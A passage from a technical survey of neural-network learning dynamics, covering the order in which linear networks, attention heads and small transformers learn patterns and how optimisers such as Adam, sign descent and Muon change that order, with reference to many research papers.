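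The second test varied the number of units and kept the unequal strengths. Extra units narrow the gap between the largest starting values, so more heads should shorten the plateaus in attention. For example, if the starting values are evenly spaced up to 0.01 and each head follows dv/dt = v², the two largest of four heads start at 0.01 and 0.0075 and would grow large at times of about 100 and 133. With 25 heads, the two largest start at 0.01 and 0.0096 and would grow large at about 100 and 104.

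The experimental results matched this, whereas extra hidden units again made little difference to the linear network. The researchers used only ten heads in their basic illustration of the steps because many heads would have made the plateaus very short.

Together, the tests separate two causes that are hard to tell apart in a single run. The first experiment alone, which used four different eigenvalues, would have been consistent with the linear explanation.

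### What the data determine and what the initial weights determine

The data determine which component the model learns next, as long as the eigenvalues are clearly different and the initial weights are small. The six runs of the main experiment support this. Their second plateau was at a loss of 0.64, and it would have been at 0.74 if the model had learned the component with eigenvalue 0.3 first.

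The initial weights determine which head learns that component and the signs of that head's weights. The vectors k and q grow in the same direction if v starts positive and in opposite directions if v starts negative. In both cases, the product vkqᵀ grows along the same component with the same sign.

Both affect the timing. In the plateau length τ/(λ²v₀), halving the starting value has the same effect as halving λ².

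The initial weights strongly affect when the components are learned, but they don't change the order, because no head is tied to a particular component. The head with the most favourable initial weights usually grows first, and by then its key and query have turned towards the strongest remaining component. In diagonal linear networks with three or more layers, the initial weights can change the order, because each product of weights is tied to one input.

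A head never turns completely toward one component. In the equations for early training, when a head has grown from ε to 1 along a component with eigenvalue λ₁, its part along a weaker component with eigenvalue λ₂ is of order ε^(1 − λ₂²/λ₁²). This is the formula for two modes of a linear network, with λ² as the strength. For ε = 0.01 and eigenvalues of 0.4 and 0.3, the weaker part is about 0.13. For eigenvalues of 0.4 and 0.39, it is about 0.8, so the head would learn a mixture that depends heavily on its initial weights.

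When eigenvalues are exactly equal, the data don't favor any direction among the equal components, so the initial weights determine the direction too. In the formula from Zhang, Singh and colleagues, the shared eigenvalue still sets the overall pace, and only the differences between the heads come from the initial weights. They write, however, that the plateau lengths in this case depend solely on the initial weights.

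The division also depends on training with plain gradient descent. Dragutinović and colleagues find that the model learns all its heads at the same time when it is trained with the simplified version of Muon described earlier.

### Several keys in one head

Heads in practical transformers have many key and query vectors. If each head has R pairs of them, all multiplied by the same value weight, it learns its first component only once v, k and q have grown together from near zero. By then v is large, so the head's remaining pairs grow exponentially and it learns their components soon after.

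With eight components and R = 4, the loss therefore had only two clear plateaus, one before the first component and one before the fifth. It had four with R = 2 and eight with R = 1. The number of clear plateaus depends on how the designer divides the weights among heads, even when the data and the final solution stay the same.

Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, removed the differences between heads by using a single head, with as many key and query vectors as the inputs have entries. Its initial weight matrices are small multiples of the identity, so every direction starts the same. The inputs are white, but the rules w come from two groups that share some directions. The directions therefore differ only in their strength in the data, which alone sets the order in which they are learned.

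A shared direction is twice as strong as one that belongs to a single group, because it occurs in the rules of both groups. The model learns the shared directions first, in a time proportional to 1/α, where α is the initial scale. Learning the separate directions then takes a time proportional to only ln(1/α), because the value weight has already grown. In a simulation with six shared and four separate directions and α = 0.005, the separate ones stayed close to their initial values until the model had learned the shared ones. The derivation of these times assumes a relation between the two growth curves.

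Frequency directly explains the order here, since shared directions are stronger only because more of the rules use them. Counting effective heads would not reveal this order, because the model uses one head throughout.

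## Small transformers learning sequence statistics

The transformers in language models apply the softmax to their attention scores and predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from a long sequence of earlier tokens. There is no exact solution for their training, but researchers can still test the predicted order by generating sequences from rules they choose, because they then know how strong and how common each pattern is.

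### Weight changes gain rank step by step

Part of the theory of linear networks carries over to transformers. In *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase*, Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues (2023) studied a transformer in which every attention matrix is diagonal and training changes only the attention weights. The output then depends on those weights only through products of pairs. Each key entry multiplies the matching query entry, and each value entry multiplies the matching entry of the output matrix, which is applied to the result of attention. The output of a diagonal linear network depends on the same kind of products, but linearly.

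As the initial scale α shrinks to zero, at most one product becomes nonzero in each stage, and each stage lasts a time proportional to ln(1/α). Each stage therefore raises the rank of the key–query or value–output matrix by at most one, in a single head.

The proof also requires training to follow gradient flow and the network to be smooth, which rules out ReLUs. No two products may become active at the same moment. At each plateau, the active weights must sit at a strict minimum of the loss, and small disturbances must not change where they settle next. The researchers checked these last two conditions only in experiments with a single small attention head. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, can violate the strict-minimum condition because the weights may keep growing without limit.

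Boix-Adserà and colleagues then dropped these restrictions. They trained vision transformers on three image collections and GPT-2, a language model, on Wikipedia text, using full matrices, cross-entropy and Adam, the most common optimiser for transformers. They computed the stable rank of the change in the key–query and value–output matrices since initialisation. Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest of those squares, so three equal modes give a stable rank of 3. The stable rank of the change rose gradually and stayed low compared with that of the initial weights. In a vision transformer, the steps were clearer when the initial weights were smaller.

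None of this shows that covariance strength sets the order. In the proof, each weight product grows from the initial scale at a speed set by its gradient, and the first to finish growing is the next to become active. In a diagonal linear network, that gradient is the residual covariance of one input. In a transformer, it is the average product of the remaining error and the output's sensitivity to that weight product, which depends on the other weights. If a head's value–output product is zero, the head contributes nothing, so changing its attention pattern has no effect. The gradient of every key–query product is therefore zero at the start, whatever the data contain, so only a value–output product can become active first.

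### A covariance that grows with attention

In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) isolated this dependence in a task with one relevant token. Each input is a sequence of T random vectors with d entries, and the correct output is W\*x_T, a fixed matrix times the last vector. The model takes an attention-weighted average of the vectors and multiplies it by a matrix W. It has to learn both W\* and to attend to the last vector.

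The covariance between the last vector and the output never changes. But W receives the weighted average of all the vectors, whose covariance with the output is only α times as large, where α is now the attention on the last vector. Attention starts out uniform over the T vectors, so α is initially 1/T. With 512 vectors, the covariance available to W is initially 1/512 of the covariance in the data. Once the last vector's score is 3 higher than the others, α is 0.038 and the available covariance is 19 times its initial value.

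Let w be the progress of W towards W\*, and Δa the lead of the last vector's score over the others. Near the start, gradient flow is approximately

dw/dt = (1 + Δa)/(T√d)  and  dΔa/dt = w/(T√d).

These are the equations for a mode of strength 1/(T√d) in a two-layer linear network near the start of training. Both w and Δa begin at zero, so attention does not change until W has learned something. After that, W and attention speed up each other's learning. The plateau's length is proportional to T√d, up to a logarithmic factor, and simulations of the model closely matched this scaling.

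The linear theory therefore still describes this model, provided that the strength includes the model's attention at that point. A covariance computed from the relevant token alone would leave out the sequence length, which affects the plateau more than d does.

Zucchet and colleagues used Adam to train a standard transformer with two layers and four heads on a version of the task in which the relevant position varied and was marked in the input. The length of the plateau grew as T^0.80 with sequence length T and as d^1.29 with dimension d. Sequence length and dimension still predicted the learning time, but the exponents depended on the architecture, the optimiser and details of the task.

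### What repetition changes

If the relevant vector occurs B times in a sequence of length T, uniform attention already gives it a weight of B/T. The theory then predicts a plateau B times shorter. The fitted exponent of B was −0.99 in the simple model and −0.80 in the transformer.

Repetition across sequences works less directly. Suppose that in a share p of the sequences, the relevant vector is always the same one. The plateau length is then proportional to

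T√d / √(p²d + (1 − p)²).

With d = 64 and p = 0.5, repetition makes it about a quarter as long, even when the test data contain no repeated vector. W first learns the direction of the repeated vector, as the linear theory predicts for a pattern with a large covariance. Learning this direction is enough to draw attention to the right position, which raises the covariance available for every other direction. A frequent item can therefore speed up the learning of other items, even though repetition makes them rarer. The advantage is temporary because the rarer directions take longer to learn completely.

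The same effects appeared in a task that requires two attention steps. The transformer received a list of key–value pairs followed by one of the keys, and had to output the matching value. Transformers usually solve this with a circuit called an induction head. One layer copies each token's identity to the next position, and a later layer attends to the position where the copied token matches the current one.

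The time to reach 5 percent accuracy grew as the number of different tokens to the power 0.79 and the number of pairs to the power 2.25, so learning took almost five times as long when the number of pairs doubled. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that the second exponent is high because the model has to learn two attention patterns together. Repetition within a sequence made learning up to four times as fast, and repetition across sequences up to twice as fast. But with too much repetition, the model could learn a shortcut such as choosing the most frequent value, which fails when nothing repeats.

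### From shorter to longer contexts

Induction heads also let a transformer collect statistics from its input sequence. A unigram predictor counts how often each symbol has occurred so far. A bigram predictor counts which symbols followed earlier occurrences of the current symbol, a trigram predictor does the same for the last two symbols, and so on.

In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers on sequences built from two or three different symbols. A new Markov chain generated each sequence, so the probabilities of the next symbol depended only on the current one, and the models had to infer them anew for each sequence. They first gave every symbol the same probability, then used unigram counts, and then switched abruptly to bigram counts.

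The simpler unigram solution seems to have delayed learning of the bigram solution. When the researchers changed the training sequences so that unigram counts were useless, the models learned the bigram solution sooner, even when tested on sequences of the original type. Learning a simple part first therefore doesn't always help a model learn the rest, although it does for functions of low leap complexity.

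*Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (Varre, Yüce and Flammarion, 2025) explains why training can stay for a long time at predictors that use fewer preceding symbols. With cross-entropy, the gradient for any weight is the average product of the prediction error and the sensitivity of the model's log-probabilities to that weight. Suppose the model predicts as well as possible from the last symbol alone, and this sensitivity depends only on the last symbol and the chain. Then, among sequences from one chain that end in the same symbol, the sensitivity is constant and the errors average to zero, so their product also averages to zero. The gradient is therefore zero even though using the second-to-last symbol would improve the prediction.

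The residual error has zero covariance with everything that a small change to the weights could add to the prediction. The older symbol carries information throughout, but the network has no working path to it. In the weights constructed by Varre and colleagues, a first-layer head that would copy an older symbol outputs nothing, and the second layer does not use that head's output. Changing only one of these has no effect on the prediction, as at the saddles of a two-layer linear network.

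Their theorem covers predictors of any length, but the gradient vanishes completely only when the sequences are infinitely long and the weights infinitely large. It also describes individual points without proving that training reaches them.

An experiment suggests that small transformers learn sequence statistics in stages. Varre and colleagues trained a simplified transformer with two first-layer heads on sequences of 32 symbols, drawn from an alphabet of five, in which each symbol depended on the previous two. At first, both heads spread their attention evenly. Both then attended to the previous symbol, and the model behaved like a bigram predictor. Late in training, one head shifted to the symbol before that, and the model became a trigram predictor.

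The strength of the patterns cannot explain this order, because the researchers drew the chains at random so that the last two symbols are equally informative on average. They show that, under some assumptions, predictors that use only the older of the two symbols are also stationary points.

The order of learning may depend on how many attention patterns the network has to combine, much as learning a product of bits depends on the number of new bits. To find earlier occurrences of the current symbol, the second layer needs one head that copies the previous symbol to each position. To match the symbol before the current one as well, it needs two heads, one that looks back one position and one that looks back two.

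### Positions with known strengths

Strength can still determine the order in which a transformer learns patterns if every pattern needs only one attention step. In *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026) trained a one-layer transformer with three heads on sequences in which the next token depends on the previous twelve, divided into three groups of four. Each group has a fixed matrix that turns its average token into scores for the next one, and the matrices differ in magnitude by a constant factor.

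The size of the matrices predicted the order of learning. By step 60, all three heads attended mainly to the group with the largest matrix. By step 300, one had moved to the second group, and by step 1,000 each group had its own head. The stages also appeared when the researchers reversed which positions mattered most, so they do not depend on nearby positions mattering most.

A simplified regression version of the task shows how a matrix's size affects attention. It has one position per group, white inputs and perpendicular matrices of sizes m₁ > m₂ > m₃. While attention is uniform, a head's value matrix moves towards a mixture of all three matrices, each in proportion to its size. The push on the head's attention towards group k is the overlap between this mixture and group k's matrix, so it is proportional to m_k². If one matrix is 1.5 times as large as another, the push towards its group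 is 2.25 times as strong.

Once the heads have learned the first group, they give the others almost no attention. The covariance from which a head could learn about the second group is m₂ times the small amount of attention the head still gives that group. The softmax also barely responds to changes in the scores when nearly all the attention is on one position. Both effects prolong the plateau.

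Eventually one head diverges from the others. Its values start to change before its attention moves, so it briefly adds an incorrect term for the first group, and the other heads learn values that cancel this term. Yüksel and colleagues found the same cancellation in transformers trained on the original task.

They proved that nearly identical heads stay together for a limited time and that exactly identical heads converge on the strongest group. For the later stages, they assumed that the departing head already leans towards the next group and that the other heads adjust much faster than it does.

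When the three matrices were equally large, the model learned one group first, apparently by chance, and then the other two together. A linear network would have learned equally strong modes all at once. When the heads started identical, the model learned only the first group.

The amount of data also mattered. With 600 training sequences, the model learned to attend to the first two groups but gave the third very little weight.

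In another model of softmax attention, two patterns of equal strength are learned at very different times. Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, hid one token carrying a signal among tokens of pure noise and trained the heads to find it. In one test, the signal was the sum of two directions of strength 2, one constant and one whose sign changed at random from sequence to sequence. With 10,000-dimensional tokens, the heads began to align with the constant direction at a time of about 1 and with the sign-changing one at about 10.

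The changing direction averages to zero, so training does not move a head toward it until the head already points slightly along it. The resulting delay grows with the logarithm of the dimension. Among directions that average to zero, the heads learned those with more variance first, as the linear theory would suggest. But the theory's ranking by strength applies only within this group.

### Frequent sequences against simple ones

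The n-gram experiments above used the same kind of chain for every training sequence, so they cannot show whether a model would learn a simple pattern first even if it were rare. In *In-Context Occam's Razor*, Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2-style transformers on a mixture of two kinds. In order-1 sequences, the next symbol depends only on the current one, so bigram statistics are enough to predict it. In order-3 sequences, it depends on the last three, which requires tetragram statistics. The share of order-1 sequences ranged from 10 to 90 percent across mixtures, and each batch had 32 or 64 sequences.

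The models learned to use bigram statistics on order-1 sequences even when these were a small share of the training data. They took longer to learn tetragram statistics as the share of order-3 sequences fell, and when order-3 sequences were rare, the models tended to keep using bigram statistics on them. Larger batches partly offset this.

Frequency therefore matters much more for the complex pattern than for the simple one. At a share of 10 percent, a batch of 32 contains about three of the rarer sequences. The models could learn bigram statistics from three order-1 sequences per step, but tetragram statistics were hard to learn from the same number of order-3 sequences. Neither the share nor the order of the chain predicted the learning time by itself.

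The experiment does not completely separate frequency from simplicity. Order-3 sequences also train the network to look back one symbol, because matching the last three symbols includes matching the last one. The parts needed for bigrams may therefore get far more training than the share of order-1 sequences suggests. Training on order-3 sequences alone was not enough to make models use bigram statistics on order-1 sequences, where they used tetragram statistics instead.

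Shorter histories also recur more often within a sequence, and this more frequent evidence is part of what makes bigrams simpler. With three symbols and 300 positions, each single symbol occurs about 100 times on average, while each of the 27 possible three-symbol histories occurs about 11 times.

A six-layer, six-head transformer with 30-dimensional embeddings learned bigram but not tetragram statistics. All the larger models learned both, generally faster as size increased.

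### Random grammars

Grammars with random rules imitate the nested structure of natural sentences. In *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages*, Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta (2026) used such a grammar to generate sequences of four tokens, expanding a top symbol into two hidden symbols and each of these into two visible tokens. They trained a two-layer transformer to predict the fourth token from the first three. The third and fourth tokens come from the same hidden symbol, while the first two are related to the fourth only through the top symbol.

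In a dense grammar, where each symbol has many likely expansions, the model first learned to use the third token, in a time proportional to V, the number of different symbols. It learned to use the first two tokens later, in a time roughly proportional to V³. With 48 symbols, the plateau between these stages lasted about a thousand times as long as the first stage. In a sparse grammar, where each symbol has only a handful of likely expansions, the model learned to use all three tokens in a single stage, in a time roughly proportional to √V.

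Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta derived the times for learning to predict one token from its sibling using a much simpler model, a table with one adjustable score for each pair of tokens. In a dense grammar, a weaker correlation between two tokens gives their score a smaller gradient, but the score also needs to change less. These effects cancel, so the learning time doesn't depend on the correlation strength, for the same reason that all the modes of a one-layer linear network reach half their final values at the same time.

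The remaining factor is how often the pair occurs. A typical pair makes up about 1/V² of the data in the dense grammar, while a pair that the sparse grammar allows makes up about 1/V. Under Adam, the learning time is proportional to one over the square root of this frequency, which gives V for the dense grammar and √V, apart from a logarithm, for the sparse one. Under plain SGD, it would be proportional to one over the frequency.

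The derivation assumes small batches, but the transformers used larger ones, so it is only a rough guide for them. It also doesn't cover the first two tokens. Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta don't explain the V³ law, so they also don't explain why the dense grammar has a second stage. The sparse grammar has no plateau even though its first two tokens add relatively more information than those of the dense grammar, so how much information the tokens add does not predict the delay.

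*Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) also found stages in how GPT-2-style models learn artificial grammars. The models first learned trigram statistics, and their later drops in loss coincided with the appearance of hidden levels of the grammar in their internal representations.

Models that learn nearby relations first can still learn broad categories before their subcategories. *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026) describes models that first treated each broad word category as uniform and distinguished its subcategories only later. Early in training, they produced unseen sequences that followed the broad pattern. The result was the same for six orders of the categories in the sentence. A linear network learns the animals and plants in the same broad-to-fine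 order.

### Noisy parity

In a parity task, the label has no covariance with any single input. In Paren's version, the input is d random bits, and the label depends on whether a hidden half of them contains an odd or even number of 1s. Paren trained GPT-style transformers and plain fully connected networks on this task, with a fixed budget of 10,000 steps.

For plain networks, more training examples helped. They reliably learned 16-bit parities from 8,000 examples and 22-bit parities from ten times as many. Transformers did best with 8,000 examples. On new examples for each batch, with no repetition at all, they failed on parities of more than 10 bits. These are the transformers' results for 18 bits:

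| Different training examples | Accuracy on training examples | Accuracy on new examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3% | 53.7% |
| 8,000 | 88.9% | 75.7% |
| 24,000 | 59.4% | 54.9% |
| 80,000 | 50.6% | 50.1% |

The transformer memorised the examples in the smallest data set, but it did not fit even the training data in the largest within the allotted steps. It was learning too slowly, since with ten times as many steps it learned the 18-bit parity perfectly from 80,000 examples.

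The number of repetitions alone did not predict the learning time either. When Paren increased the number of steps in proportion to the data, so that each example appeared about 320 times, transformers could learn longer parities from larger data sets. But at 22 bits, training accuracy was 90.4 percent with 24,000 examples and 77.1 percent with 240,000, despite ten times as many steps.

Chance correlations in small data sets may contribute to this. Among 8,000 random examples, the covariance between a single bit and the label (both written as ±1) is typically about 0.01 instead of zero, and it stays the same on every pass. With new examples in every batch, such covariances average out. Paren suggests a related explanation, that more varied data make the gradient noisier relative to its signal, but did not measure this.

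In the noisy version, some labels are wrong. If 80 percent are right, the average product of the parity and the label is 0.6 instead of 1. Wrong labels therefore affect only the pattern's strength, while additional bits affect only its complexity. Compared with plain networks, transformers lost less accuracy from wrong labels and more from additional bits, so complexity was more important relative to strength for the transformers.

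The comparison does not isolate the effect of attention. The transformers had about 35 times as many weights as the plain networks and a lower learning rate, and only they used weight decay and dropout, two methods for limiting overfitting. Paren also measured accuracy after a given number of steps, which reflects learning time only indirectly.

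## Training with Adam, sign descent and Muon

Nearly every derivation of the order of learning so far assumes that each weight moves in proportion to its gradient. Developers usually train transformers with Adam, and some now use Muon. Neither optimiser keeps that proportion. Under plain gradient descent, a network learns strong modes early because they produce large gradients. An optimiser that evens out the gradients can therefore change or even reverse the order of learning.

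### How Adam rescales an update

Adam keeps two running averages for every weight. At each step, it takes the weight's gradient g and computes

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g  and  v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g².

Adam then changes the weight by −ηm/(√v + ε), where η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. It also corrects both averages, but this matters only in the first steps. With β₁ = 0.9, m covers roughly the last 10 steps. With β₂ = 0.95, v covers roughly the last 20 steps, and with β₂ = 0.999, it covers roughly the last 1,000.

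Suppose one weight has a steady gradient of 0.01 and another has a steady gradient of 0.00001. For each weight, m settles at g and √v settles at |g|, so both weights move by about η per step. Gradient descent would move the first weight a thousand times as far as the second.

When a weight's gradient is steady, Adam's update depends only on the gradient's sign. Sign descent moves every weight by η against the sign of its gradient, and theorists often study it in place of Adam because its path is easier to calculate. It approximates Adam well when gradients change slowly, but less well when a weight's gradient is close to zero on most steps and large on a few, as happens with rare words.

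### The thousandth word

Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law: the kth most frequent word has a frequency proportional to 1/k. *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (Kunstner and Bach, 2025) analyzes how this affects the training of a one-layer network that predicts the next word from the current one with squared loss. Both words are one-hot encoded, so the network has one weight for each pair of words. The correct weight from word i to word j is the probability that j follows i.

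If word i makes up a share πᵢ of the text, the gradient for that weight is πᵢ times its remaining error. Each step of gradient descent therefore multiplies the error by 1 − ηπᵢ, and the learning time is proportional to 1/πᵢ. With small steps, the thousandth most frequent word takes a thousand times as long to learn as the most frequent one. A larger step size does not help, because training becomes unstable if the steps are too large for the most frequent word.

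Under sign descent, the weight moves by η per step regardless of πᵢ until it reaches its correct value, so the time depends only on how far it has to move. The table compares the two optimisers, with a learning rate of 0.001 for sign descent and 0.1/π₁ for gradient descent.

| Rank of current word | Probability of next word | Half-way, gradient descent | Half-way, sign descent |
|---|---|---|---|
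| 1 | 0.4 | 7 steps | 200 steps |
| 1 | 0.04 | 7 steps | 20 steps |
| 1,000 | 0.4 | 6,931 steps | 200 steps |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 6,931 steps | 20 steps |

Gradient descent learns frequent words first, and it learns all continuations of a given word at the same relative rate. Sign descent learns the thousandth most frequent word on the same schedule as the most frequent one, but for each word it finishes learning the unlikely continuations before the likely ones. It also never fully converges, because each weight keeps oscillating around its correct value after reaching it. Smaller steps reduce the oscillation but make training slower.

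Kunstner and Bach calculated the effect on the total loss, assuming that the continuations of each word also follow Zipf's law. The number of steps needed to reduce the excess loss to a fraction ε of its initial value grows as d^(1−ε) for gradient descent, where d is the vocabulary size, and as √d for sign descent with a well-chosen step size. For 32,000 words and ε = 0.1, their formulas give about 5,700 steps for gradient descent and 200 for sign descent. Training runs on web text with a vocabulary of this size came close to the predicted curves.

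Sign descent scales worse than gradient descent when word frequencies fall faster than Zipf's law, for example as 1/k². Gradient descent then needs no more steps for a larger vocabulary, while sign descent still needs a number proportional to √d. This is because a few words account for most of the loss, and gradient descent learns those quickly. Under Zipf's law with 32,000 words, the words after the thousandth still make up 32 percent of the text, so slow progress on them keeps the loss high.

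### Imbalance as a cause

Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) proposed the explanation by word frequency in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*. They trained a small GPT-2 model on Wikipedia text and sorted the words to be predicted into ten groups by frequency, each covering about a tenth of the data. SGD made little or no progress on the rare words, while Adam made progress on all ten groups.

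Rare words differ from common ones in more than frequency, so the researchers also created the imbalance artificially. They took the MNIST digits, with about 5,000 images in each of 10 classes, and added about 10,000 new classes with 5 images each, made by copying digits and stamping a barcode in the corner. Gradient descent and Adam both brought the loss to zero on the original digits. On the enlarged set, Adam learned both the common and the rare classes, but gradient descent made almost no progress on the rare ones, which made up half the data.

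The same gap appeared when training used all the data at every step, so it does not come from random batches missing the rare classes. In a small transformer, sign descent did about as well as Adam. Rescaling the whole gradient to a fixed length helped much less, which suggests that Adam's advantage comes from rescaling each weight's update separately. Giving rare classes more weight in the loss also helped SGD.

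Kunstner and colleagues do not claim that class imbalance is the only reason for Adam's advantage, and they show that it does not always slow gradient descent. If the inputs of all examples are nearly perpendicular, gradient descent fits each example separately and learns rare classes as fast as common ones. Class frequency matters when examples of the same class share input directions, because their gradients then add up.

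Language models use softmax and cross-entropy instead of squared loss. In *Provable Benefit of SignGD*, Yadav and colleagues proved a similar result for a model with this loss. They started from a one-layer transformer, froze everything except its output layer, then removed attention, and finally gave all words the same embedding. Sign descent kept its advantage over SGD at every stage. The last model has one score per word and learns only word frequencies.

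The gradient for a word's score is its predicted probability minus its true one. With 10,000 words and equal initial scores, every predicted probability is 0.0001. The true probabilities of the 5,000th and 10,000th words are about 0.00002 and 0.00001, so the gradients for their scores differ by only 0.00001. But the 5,000th word is twice as frequent as the 10,000th, so their scores have to end up ln 2 ≈ 0.69 apart. At the initial rate and with a step size of 1, gradient descent would need about 68,000 steps to produce that gap.

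Yadav and colleagues proved that, for a small fixed error and a fixed step size, the number of steps gradient descent needs grows almost in proportion to the vocabulary size d. For sign descent, it grows only about as fast as (log d)². They have no such proof for Adam, although Adam also did well in their experiments. The existing theory they examined guarantees no more for Adam than for gradient descent.

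### Equal steps for every mode

Adam and sign descent equalise updates across individual weights, whereas Muon equalises them across the modes of a whole weight matrix. Spectral descent, a simplified version of Muon, takes the singular value decomposition of the gradient matrix and replaces every nonzero singular value with 1, so a gradient of [0.02 0; 0 0.01] becomes [1 0; 0 1]. Muon does this approximately, using a fast iterative method and a gradient averaged over recent steps.

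Dragutinović and colleagues derive the consequence for a two-layer linear network with white inputs, following an earlier proof by Vasudeva and colleagues. Let p and q again be the strengths of a mode in the first and second layer. Under spectral descent, both grow at a constant speed of 1 until their product reaches s, whereas under gradient flow the growth of each depends on the other. Starting from nearly zero, the strength of the mode in the network is therefore

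a(t) = t², up to a maximum of s,

and the network finishes learning the mode at time √s. Since every mode follows the same curve, the weak ones finish first. The table below shows this for the animals and plants. The two columns of times use different units, so only the order within each column is comparable.

| Mode | Strength s | Half-way, gradient flow | Half-way, spectral descent |
|---|---|---|---|
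| what all four items share | 2.65 | 1.49 | 1.15 |
| animals against plants | 1.73 | 2.15 | 0.93 |
| canary against salmon | 1 | 3.45 | 0.71 |
| oak against rose | 1 | 3.45 | 0.71 |

Spectral descent also changes the direction of the temporary mistakes. Under gradient flow, the prediction that a salmon flies rises to 0.38 before returning to zero. Under spectral descent, the canary–salmon mode, which lowers this prediction, finishes growing before the two broader modes that raise it, so the prediction falls to −0.26 at time 1 before returning to zero.

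The same equation also changes when the network learns the frequent exception and the broad rule. Their final strengths are 1 and 8, however often the items occur, so spectral descent reaches half strength at time 0.71 for the exception and time 2 for the rule. A rule shared by more items or properties now takes longer to learn, because its final strength is higher but its learning speed is the same. Under gradient descent, frequency and breadth both speed up learning, because they increase the mode strength, which sets the learning speed.

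When components finish in order of distance, the weak ones don't always finish first. In linear attention with long prompts, the correct weight for a component with eigenvalue λ is 1/λ, so the strong components have the shortest distance to go. Dragutinović and colleagues show that spectral descent learns each component in a time proportional to λ^(−1/3). A component with eigenvalue 0.1 therefore takes 1.6 times as long as one with eigenvalue 0.4, whereas their plateaus under gradient descent differ by a factor of 16 if the heads start equal. Spectral descent finishes the components in the same order as gradient descent, but all heads grow at once, with no plateaus between them.

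These results assume that the initial weights are already aligned with the modes. This assumption is harmless under gradient descent, because small random weights align with the strong modes before they grow. Dragutinović and colleagues note that this alignment does not happen in linear attention under spectral descent, because the weights grow equally in every direction. Even so, the heads learned together in their simulations from random weights.

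Sign descent follows the same equations as Muon if each mode corresponds to a single weight in each layer, as in a diagonal linear network. In other networks the two methods differ. Adam is also hard to analyze there because it rescales each weight's update separately, which can mix the modes.

### What a network loses without the stages

Dragutinović and colleagues argue that learning in stages acts as an implicit curriculum. A network that can use only one mode or head at first may find structure shared by several parts of the task. If all the modes or heads grow at once, different parts of the network can learn related things separately.

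Their clearest evidence comes from a linear network with seven types of input and seven types of output, all connected through one hidden layer. Each type of input has its own code for the numbers 1 to 4, and the network has to turn each number into the same vector at every output. The researchers trained it on only 14 of the 49 input-output pairings. With SGD, the network also gave the right answers for the other 35, and its hidden layer had a rank of about 4. With spectral descent, it fitted the training pairings perfectly but failed on the others, and the rank was much higher.

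The theory explains this difference. A route shared by all pairings receives gradients from each of them, so it grows fastest under gradient descent and accounts for most of the learned mapping. Spectral descent removes this advantage by taking a step of the same size in every direction.

They found a similar contrast in two-layer transformers with softmax attention. The models learned to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3, and were then tested on steps of −2. The model trained with SGD did nearly as well on these as on steps of 2, while those trained with Muon, Adam and AdamW (Adam with weight decay) did poorly.

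This second result is fragile. SGD's advantage disappeared when the researchers switched to cross-entropy loss, normalised the activations, added the usual fully connected layers, or reduced the rank of the heads from 12 to 8 or 4. The experiment shows that the choice of optimiser can determine whether a transformer finds a shared rule, but it gives little reason to expect the same in a large language model, which normally has cross-entropy loss, normalisation and fully connected layers.

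A third experiment shows that the usual learning order can also do harm. Each MNIST training image contained a digit and one bright pixel whose position also indicated the label. When the digit and pixel disagreed at test time, a convolutional network trained with SGD mostly followed the digit, and one trained with Muon mostly followed the pixel. But when the pixel in the training images was bright enough, SGD did worse than Muon on images without the pixel. The linear theory suggests this result, since SGD favours the stronger feature and greater brightness makes the pixel stronger than the digit.

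### Rare words in small batches

The sign descent calculations above use the exact gradient, averaged over all the data. In practice, each step uses one batch, and most batches don't contain a given rare word. Suppose a weight has gradient g in a share π of the batches and zero in the rest. If Adam averages over long enough periods, m is about πg and √v about g√π, so the update is proportional to √π. Frequency still matters, but less than under SGD. With one word per batch, the thousandth most common word would take about 32 times as long to learn as the most common, instead of a thousand times. The learning times on random grammars contained the same square root.

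*Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (Kar, 2026) shows that adaptive optimizers also push the output scores of rare tokens too low. A rare token's score gets a large push up when the token is the correct answer and a small push down when it is not. Under SGD, these pushes balance when the predicted probability equals the true frequency. Adam divides each push by √v, which is largest just after the token has appeared. This shrinks the large push up, while the small pushes down grow stronger as v decays. Sign descent is the extreme case because it makes every push the same size. If a token appears in one batch out of a thousand, its score moves up once and down 999 times, so it keeps falling.

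Kar solved the case of a token that appears at regular intervals for RMSProp, which is Adam without the averaging of gradients (β₁ = 0). Let κ be the number of steps between appearances, multiplied by 1 − β₂. If κ is fixed and the interval is long, the predicted probability settles at

κ / (2(e^(κ/2) − 1))

times the true frequency. This is 77 percent for κ = 1 and 3 percent for κ = 10. A lower learning rate does not change the result, but a β₂ closer to 1 or a larger batch does.

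A small language model trained with Adam on artificial data assigned the rarest tokens probabilities with a geometric mean of about 7 percent of their true frequency when β₂ was 0.95, and 94 percent when β₂ was 0.999. The bias was larger than the formula predicts because tokens arrive at irregular intervals and some gaps are very long.

This complicates the claim that Adam learns rare words faster, because Adam can move their scores quickly and still leave them at the wrong value. Chang and Bergen's halfway mark would not reveal the error, since it depends on the best result the model itself reaches for each word. But large-scale pretraining uses millions of tokens per batch, and Kar expects κ to exceed 1 at that batch size only for extremely rare tokens. Whether the effect is measurable in large language models is an open question.

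Small batches also reduce Adam's lead over SGD. Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025), in *Is your batch size the problem?*, trained a language model with 160 million weights on 1.3 billion tokens and tuned both optimisers. SGD with momentum matched Adam with 64 sequences per batch, but fell increasingly far behind as the batches grew to 256 and 1,024 sequences. On models with 410 million and 1 billion weights, SGD with momentum outperformed Adam with batches of 8 and 16 sequences. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) also attributes SGD's poor reputation partly to overly large batches and poor tuning.

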